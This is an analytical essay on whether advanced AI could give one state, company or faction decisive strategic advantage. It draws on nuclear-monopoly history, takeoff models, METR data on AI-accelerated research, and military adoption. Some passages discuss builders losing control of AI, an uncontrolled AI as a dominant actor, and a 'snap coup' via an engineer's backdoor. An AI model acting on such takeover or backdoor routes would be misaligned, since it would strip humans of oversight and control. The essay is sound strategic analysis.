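# Whether advanced AI could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, and how to prepare

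## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead over every rival so large that its holder could dominate them all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase its current meaning in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines became smarter than people. He defined it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The idea has since spread from philosophy to policy. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that whoever controls superintelligent AI could probably overpower everyone who lacks it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale sees the same assumption in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

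The debate relies on four other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not AGI, because the definition requires breadth.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Writers disagree about how large the gap must be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites some who mean a system smarter than the brightest individuals and others who mean one smarter than all of humanity combined.

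An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds research further. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

In nuclear strategy, second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A first strike against a country that has it is pointless. Anyone who wants to dominate a nuclear power therefore has to overcome that capability by stopping the country's leaders from ordering retaliation, destroying its weapons, or making the retaliation bearable.

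### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom measures success by whether the holder of the advantage could form a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilisation would end up with a singleton. An actor with a decisive lead in AI could form one by keeping everyone else from catching up, and with good enough surveillance it might never end.

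Bostrom distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from using it, but pimpale thinks this is a mistake. pimpale argues that an option no government would ever take hardly counts as an advantage. For example, a bioweapon that kills 99 percent of humanity might tempt a terrorist group, but it is useless to a democracy. So pimpale's definition requires both the ability to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology and a plausible political will to do it. That definition works well enough for predicting who would actually take over, but badly for predicting how rivals will behave, because they can see the capability but can only guess at the will. The term here therefore means a position of superiority sufficient to dominate all rivals, whether or not the holder uses it.

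People often confuse a DSA with a first-mover advantage, which is any benefit from reaching a capability before rivals do and may be small or last only six months. The power to destroy a rival is not enough for a DSA either. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating rivals may be much harder than threatening to destroy them, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from attack. For example, two countries with large hydrogen-bomb arsenals can each destroy the other, but neither has a DSA.

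Some writers claim something stronger, an "overwhelming" advantage with which the leader could disarm its opponents quickly and with little or no loss to itself. The smaller loss matters a good deal because it weakens the restraints on using the advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists the restraints on human governments: they rarely risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, their coalitions can split, and they face moral and political consequences for mass killing. A government that could disarm every other country without a single death would be free of most of these restraints, but all of them would still apply to one with a bare DSA, where the holder wins but loses thirty cities.

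### Who might hold it

The usual candidate for a decisive strategic advantage is a state, but it could also be a company, a faction within a state, or an AI system that nobody controls.

A company's small size relative to the world economy is an obstacle to gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants started from the estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One of them replied that the team would only have to beat the world's armies, which are a small part of the world's economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was unpersuaded. He thought somebody was far more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing other people's. The leading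 AI companies now spend much more than a billion dollars, so the gain they would need is smaller, but Christiano's objection does not depend on its size.

It also explains why smaller actors would have to behave differently from states. A state can reveal a weapon and win by threat alone, but a company or a faction generally has to hide what it has, since its own government would otherwise neutralise it. As pimpale notes, a hidden capability is worth nothing until its owner uses it. Amadori and colleagues describe a related danger, a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system, perhaps through a back door that one engineer inserted, turns it against the government that thought it was in charge.

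Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps, two of which disagree about whether the AI itself would end up dominant. Adherents of the *dominance doctrine* hold that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. Adherents of the *extinction doctrine* largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but expect its builders to lose control of it, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Adherents of the *replacement doctrine* think AI will take over much or nearly all of human work without giving anyone a weapon that can defeat everyone else, and without ending civilisation.

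The scheme is useful because it shows that dominance depends on an assumption about control that many of the people most impressed by AI reject. But it only describes positions, using quotations, and doesn't indicate how likely each one is. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive in several countries at about the same time, with nuclear deterrence intact, also doesn't fit comfortably in any of the three camps.

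Most of the literature is about states, usually the United States and China, and states are the main subject here too.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. That period is the nearest thing to a modern test case of a decisive strategic advantage.

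The United States had few atomic bombs in the first years of its nuclear monopoly. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* counts 6 in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. These numbers were secret even from the people planning to use the bombs. *The Early War Plans*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an early plan that assigned 196 bombs to 20 Soviet urban centres when the whole stockpile was nine. The planners also expected to lose up to 35 percent of the attacking aircraft.

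The planners also did not think the bomb would win a war by itself. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff delivered the Harmon Report, a study of what atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would achieve. According to Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the committee estimated that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, would not appreciably weaken the public's will, and might unite the population against the United States. The war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved that December reflected this estimate. According to Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, they assumed that the Western allies could not hold Western Europe and would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945.

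The monopoly's benefits were mostly defensive. It gave the United States the confidence to make security commitments, especially the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, and it offset the Soviet army in Europe. *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, observes that it also let the government put off hard choices about strategy. During the Berlin crisis, in July 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, though these particular planes could not carry atomic bombs.

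The atomic bomb was a poor tool for extracting concessions. At a reception during the London foreign ministers' meeting of September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* treats the episode as crude atomic diplomacy. According to Holloway, Stalin responded with a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". He feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, so he conceded less than he might have without the bomb. A gentler approach, the Baruch plan of 1946, also failed. Under the plan, the United States would have handed its weapons to an international agency, and the great powers would have had no veto over penalties. Stalin refused because he saw that the Western bloc would outvote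 him.

That left preventive war, an attack made now because the rival will be stronger later. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike before the Soviet Union could arm, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported the idea at times. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini atomic tests urged that the United States be ready to take offensive measures before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs passed this to the White House and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for Truman to consider. In 1950, after the American atomic monopoly had ended, General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post.

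Gentile finds two reasons why preventive war never became policy. Americans held to the ideal that their country does not attack first, and nobody could say whether hostile rhetoric or a first Soviet bomb would be enough to justify an attack. Truman wrote later that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In the spring of 1950, *NSC 68*, a secret review of strategy by the National Security Council, stated that the United States could deliver a powerful blow, but that atomic force was not enough by itself to improve the country's position in the cold war. It added that the country was not prepared to threaten to use that force to coerce the Soviet Union into agreements.

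Commenters on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay about sudden jumps in technology, disagree about whether the United States ever had a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union. Some say it could have stopped the Soviet nuclear programme and chose not to. Others reply that it had few bombs, that its slow bombers were easy targets for the new jet fighters, and that Soviet troops would have taken Western Europe in return. The planning documents support the sceptics, at least for the years of the American nuclear monopoly. The American position arguably became stronger just after the monopoly ended. Gartner puts the number of American warheads that bombers could deliver at 549 by 1951, while the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its third bomb until the last days of 1949.

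American leaders also found it hard to tell how long their nuclear monopoly would last. The Soviet test came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, so a president who had decided to wait for a bigger arsenal would have expected more time than he had.

The United States took about five years to go from a working atomic bomb to mass production, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI model immediately. This difference supports the view that AI could give one actor a decisive advantage, although the copies would still need chips to run on, and any weapons they designed would still need factories.

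### The chain of conditions

AI would give a state a DSA only if five conditions hold. The state must have a lead, the lead must widen, and the state must convert it into usable military or economic power, for instance through what RAND calls a wonder weapon, a new capability that overturns the balance of power. The state must also be able to neutralise retaliation, and its rivals must fail to copy the technology or stop the project in time. The United States met the first two conditions with nuclear weapons in the 1940s, when its stockpile grew nearly fortyfold while the Soviet Union had none. But its own planners estimated that the bombs would not have won a war against the Soviet Union, the Soviet army could have retaliated against Western Europe, and the Soviet Union copied the weapon in four years.

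The probabilities in this table are invented. They show the effect of multiplying five uncertain estimates, each made assuming the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state has a clear lead | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| The lead widens | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| It converts into usable power | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| The holder can neutralise retaliation | 10% | 30% | 50% |
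| Rivals do not copy or stop it in time | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All five | 0.2% | 3% | 15% |

The low and high estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of five, but the final results differ by a factor of about 95. Two sensible people who disagree moderately at every step can therefore reach the point where one considers a DSA a remote possibility and the other considers it a central problem for national security.

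The multiplication is also easy to get wrong, because the conditions are not independent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress will be explosive and an 80 percent chance that it will be gradual. If it is explosive, each of the five conditions has a 90 percent chance of holding; if gradual, 40 percent. Each condition then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying five of these together gives about 3 percent. The right answer is nearly 13 percent, and almost all of it comes from the explosive case, where the conditions tend to hold together. The estimate can also be too low if it considers only one route to conversion. Pimpale's list includes drone swarms, cyberweapons, biological weapons and the capture of industry, so conversion could still happen if one route failed.

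Dependence among the conditions can also lower the figure. Rivals can copy or sabotage a project at any stage, and the faster they see a lead widening, the more reason they have to act. Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, rely on this response. If they are right, the last condition is least likely to hold in the explosive case, where the other four are most likely to hold.

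## How a small lead in AI could become a large one

A company that is four months ahead of its rivals today has a better product for four months. The same lead could matter far more if AI took over the work of improving AI, because the company's better AI would then speed up its research.

A small lead could grow if a developer trained a model that could do much of its research, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The developer would run thousands of copies of the model on its own chips to find improvements, including better algorithms that get more capability out of the same hardware. It would use these improvements to train a new model, which would take over the research and begin another round. By the time a rival four months behind finished its first round, the leader might have finished several more.

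AI researchers improve with each round of progress, but the easy ideas run out. The rounds get shorter only if the improvement outweighs the growing difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes four months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. An endless series of doublings would fit into 20 months, so progress would become extremely fast until something else limited it, such as the supply of chips. If each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

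### From months to multiples

If a leader is L months ahead and capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival, because its capability has doubled L/D times since it was where the rival is now. A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
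|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The leader's head start in time is the same across each row. Throughout the middle row, the rival will have today's leading model in four months. The leader therefore has only four months of exclusive use, which is not long if using the model means building factories.

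It is also unclear what quantity the multiples measure. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale.

The best-known attempt to measure AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

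Even a perfect scale of capability would not measure power. Suppose a model needs a certain level of skill to design a working weapon. A twofold gap could be decisive if only the leader has reached that level, while a 16-fold gap might change nothing if both have. Power also depends on chips, factories and armed forces, and on whether the rival can retaliate.

### Fast and gradual takeoffs

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the chance of one project gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends heavily on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible. A fast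 takeoff makes the doubling time, D, tiny compared with any realistic lead. If capability doubled every day, a project with a 30-day lead would be about a billion times as capable as the next one.

People who expected a gradual takeoff often concluded that no project would get far ahead. Paul Christiano, for example, expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that forecast but still estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would be able to gain such an advantage.

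The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after the arrival of iron-hulled steamships. Drawing on this kind of military history, Kokotajlo claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did at the historical pace.

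Kokotajlo argued that one project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries, even if the rest of the world combined makes far more. Each project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with and makes new discoveries fastest. He thought leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster, because they would still depend on people and institutions that work at today's speed.

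England tried to hoard its early industrial technology and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise out of the country. Kokotajlo replies that a single AI project leaks less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. That seems reasonable, but his historical claim is weaker. His examples are mostly naval, air and colonial wars in which the weaker side had no nuclear weapons, and he admits that he is no historian.

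### Kokotajlo's correction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

He explains the difference between a lead in ideas and a lead in time with two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Similarly, when every project hoards all its ideas, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but stays the same number of months ahead.

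Suppose the leader makes only 10 percent of the new discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public research. Most of its acceleration then comes from research that speeds up its rival equally. Its lead in capability grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks a great deal because the rival is also advancing much faster.

The same thing happens in the formula. Suppose one developer is four months ahead and the doubling time falls from four months to one. If each developer speeds up only through its own secret discoveries, the rival speeds up four months after the leader. The lead stays at four months, and the gap grows from twofold to sixteenfold. If the speed-up comes entirely from public ideas, both developers speed up at the same moment. The gap stays twofold, but the rival can now double in one month, so the lead shrinks to one month.

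A faster pace of progress widens a lead only if the leader is the source of much of the acceleration. In his review, Kokotajlo suggests that if one corporation did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He does not show how he derived the figure, so it is better read as a guess. He also reports that Christiano thought a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but did not think the same of a company.

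A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". Both leads probably matter, because the gap in capability affects who would win a confrontation and the gap in time limits what the leader can build before its rival has the same technology.

### Rivals one step behind

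Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a small lead would be decisive. They think a decisive strategic advantage may require a gap of many levels of AI capability. For example, AI at level 30 might allow a country to dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Advocates of racing, by contrast, seem to imagine a level of AI that would beat every lower level, including the one just below it.

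By the time one country has a superintelligent AI, its nearest rival may have a slightly older system that could search for the same weaknesses and design defences against many of the same weapons. People often overlook this when they imagine superintelligent AI facing today's armies and conclude that whoever builds it first will win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that leaders may find it hard to get many levels ahead. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so each advance requires more of them, while followers can learn from what the leader has done. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that improvements in algorithms might not follow this pattern, especially if each new model can find more efficient algorithms.

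The argument that a small lead could become a large one depends on how fast AI is improving. A rival four months behind is one doubling behind if AI capabilities double every four months, but four doublings behind if they double every month. An intelligence explosion could therefore leave two developers who started close together many doublings apart.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That risk is a good reason not to race, but it gives little reason to expect the gap between developers to stay small. A government watching a rival pull ahead could not count on the rival losing control.

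### How fast AI is improving

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days using METR's previous set of tasks. The new set lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's score by 55 percent. Most of these models had not changed, so the measured pace depends considerably on the choice of tasks.

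In April, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI time horizons were doubling every 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. At that pace, a developer with a four-month lead has models with about twice the time horizon of its rival's.

METR measures a task's length by timing people who do it, so testing long tasks takes a lot of specialists' time. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In November 2026 METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

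METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result matters more here because designing evaluations is part of AI research.

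The difference probably arises because developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up. Choosing a good research direction is one of those tasks, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was right.

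Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the benchmark trend exaggerates what AI can do in real research. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but these were tasks the company needed done.

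### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In August it had said that the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold.

Both statements can be true, because AI can lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the parts that limit overall progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has made this argument about coding, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, even instant coding can only double their output.

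The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. It interviewed about 15 people and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

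Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the figure was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

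The "twice as fast" estimate warrants caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. That lower figure could arise because Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, or because its earlier progress was unusually slow, a possibility METR raises. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most.

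Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's public statement and METR's conclusion also seem never to have differed much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic's own central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low.

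Employees' own estimates are much higher and much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the informal polls behind this figure as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions.

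If a doubled pace means that the doubling time falls from four months to two, a four-month lead grows from a twofold gap to a fourfold one, assuming rivals are still four months behind. If rivals gain the same speed-up from AI at the same moment, the gap stays twofold and the lead shrinks to two months. OpenAI and Google also use AI heavily in their own work, so Anthropic's acceleration does not by itself show that the gap between developers is growing.

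The evidence does not yet settle whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Each generation of models would have to make the next one arrive sooner, whereas a better tool can double the speed of research once without speeding it up any further. At Anthropic, AI still mostly assists human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

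In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, less than a year away. The extrapolation relies on about a year of faster progress, measured mostly on the tasks that suit AI best. This is enough evidence to take the possibility seriously, but not enough to predict when it might happen.

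### What closes a gap

A rival can close the gap without matching the leader's research. The fastest way is to steal the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The rival then has a working model without paying to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes could not raise them to level 4 or 5.

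A developer can imitate a rival's released model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This requires only ordinary access to the product. The copy may be worse than the original, but making it costs much less than discovering everything independently.

Ideas also spread through published papers and through researchers who change jobs. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that talent still moved between leading companies and countries, and that many of the best models were still open-weight, meaning anyone could download them. They took this as evidence that a real race to AGI had not begun.

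### What keeps a gap open

Computing power is the hardest advantage to copy. A thief with the same model but a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of it, for research or anything else.

Secrecy also protects a lead, and Anthropic's redactions are an example. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended them on commercial and safety grounds. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement that publishing what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

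A developer can also keep its best models to itself, which prevents rivals from distilling them. The Indian Express reports that by early November 2026, Anthropic had not released three models it finished training between July and October. Withholding models also makes leads hard to measure from outside, because a developer whose released models are level with its rivals' could be months ahead with its unreleased ones.

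### What changes when AI does the research

Of the ways to catch up, using published ideas would probably weaken first. Human researchers want credit for their discoveries and often choose employers who let them publish. Automated researchers would not put that pressure on a company, so it could keep everything its models discovered secret. Kokotajlo's correction assumes that most progress is public, which automated research could make untrue. In his car analogy, less of the acceleration would then come from the wind that pushes both cars.

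Staff moving to rivals would also matter less, partly because fewer people would understand the latest methods and partly because their knowledge would go out of date faster. If capability doubled every month, then by the time a researcher had spent six months on leave and joined a rival, the leader's AI would be 64 times as capable as when the researcher left.

Developers' best models would be harder to imitate if they stopped releasing them. They might do so once a model was more valuable for research than as a product. But selling access brings in money for more chips, so a company that withheld all its models could fall behind one that sold access. Kokotajlo thinks investors or a government could fund a leading project for about five years without such sales, and a government might well do so if it believed a decisive strategic advantage was at stake.

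Stealing a model's weights would become more valuable if the model could do AI research. Today a thief still needs skilled people to improve a stolen model, but an automated researcher could do much of that work itself, so a single theft could let the thief almost catch up with the leader overnight. A thief with as many chips as the leader could then continue at about the same pace, while one with far fewer would immediately start falling behind again and would have to keep stealing newer models.

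AI could also make theft easier or harder, since it can both find and repair weaknesses in a company's security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is unknown whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage. If attackers keep it, a large state with capable spies and plenty of chips could stay close to the leader however fast the leader's research advanced, but a smaller state with equally good spies and few chips could not.

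## Turning better AI into military power

A better AI model gives a country no military advantage until its armed forces have something they can use. People have to design a new weapon, test it, build it in quantity, fit it into the existing forces and train others to use it. AI could make design far faster, but would do much less to speed up building a shipyard or retraining an army.

### From a design to a working force

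In a few sciences, AI has already produced results decades earlier than researchers expected. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the example of a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, the AI program that all but solved the problem a few years later.

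AI does best on design problems where a computer can check each answer with little computation. Generous and colleagues estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all of them would fail, but at that price even a tiny chance of success would justify the attempt.

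Many military problems have no quick and easy way to check whether an AI's solution works. AI has predicted nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken more than a century at the old rate of about 2,500 a year. But before an army can put one of these materials on a tank, a laboratory has to make it and someone has to test it against live fire. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warned that any country that made one would keep it secret.

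Simulation can replace some physical tests. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional ones, and similar methods could work for the physics of weapons. A new missile still needs flight tests, however, because a simulation can leave out something that would make it fail.

Weapons and command systems that contain AI are also hard to test. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), most of the relevant research is older than the AI agents that armed forces now want to use, although secret programmes may have filled some of the gaps. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* notes that the US military can take over a year to certify a supplier and its model. By then, the developer will probably have released several better models.

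Production depends on factories, materials and skilled workers. Shipbuilders formally began building the US Navy's first Columbia-class nuclear missile submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. Small drones are much quicker to build, but they use technology from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. The US military pays far more for American drones, and even these often contain Chinese parts. So a country with the best AI could still depend on its rival for components.

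Armed forces then have to work out how to fight with the new weapon. A 2025 report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that the US Department of Defense had no methodical way to develop and introduce new operational concepts. AI could suggest such concepts and test them in war games, but it could not make officers accept them. Some may resist because a new way of fighting makes some existing weapons less important, which can hurt the careers of people who specialise in them.

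Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American security experts for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. The experts often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

Training takes time too. AI can give soldiers realistic practice, but a unit still has to rehearse together, and its commanders have to learn to tell when the system is wrong. Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) warns that technology without doctrine creates vulnerability. For example, a headquarters that lets AI choose its targets and has no drill for when the AI fails may be worse off than one that never used AI.

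The slow steps limit how much time faster design can save. Suppose a missile takes four years to design, two to test, three to build in quantity and one to bring into service. If AI made design 20 times faster and changed nothing else, the total would fall from ten years to a little over six. A rival four months behind in AI could start work on its own missile, or on a defence against the leader's, long before the leader's missile entered service.

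### The Gulf War argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in AI would be decisive despite these delays. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the coalition in numbers and had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers would normally want three to five times as many troops as dug-in defenders.

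The ground phase of the 1991 Gulf War lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that let crews see further at night and in dust storms. Iraq could understand all of this technology, but it still overwhelmed Iraqi forces.

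He then argues that superintelligent AI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. As in Kokotajlo's argument from naval history, a lead of two or three years would then be equivalent to 20 or 30 years at the old pace. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would do the research, and robots would build the weapons. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow progress, but says a decisive advantage would not require godlike inventions.

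Sceptics tend to overlook that a country doesn't need to replace its whole arsenal if a single invention can make its rival's arsenal much less useful. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the science would have advanced by what would have taken a century at the earlier pace. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when those submarines retire. Sensors would threaten the fleet that is supposed to survive a nuclear attack, and replacing the fleet would take far longer than improving the sensors.

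But the Gulf War shows the effect of having better weapons in service, not just better designs. The coalition's forces had trained with their equipment for years. They also had months to assemble and more than five weeks to bomb Iraq before the ground attack. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The size of the lead also matters. At ten times the old pace, a four-month lead is worth 40 months of ordinary progress. An air force whose planes are 40 months newer than its enemy's has an edge, but a much smaller one than the coalition had over Iraq in 1991. But Aschenbrenner says a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. He bases this on superhuman hacking, small drone swarms that threaten a country's leaders, and new biological weapons, all of which need much less industry than a modern army.

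Very fast progress could even discourage production. A government that expects a much better drone next month has a reason to delay ordering a million of today's. If it keeps waiting, it will have few drones even though its designs are excellent.

### RAND's wonder weapons

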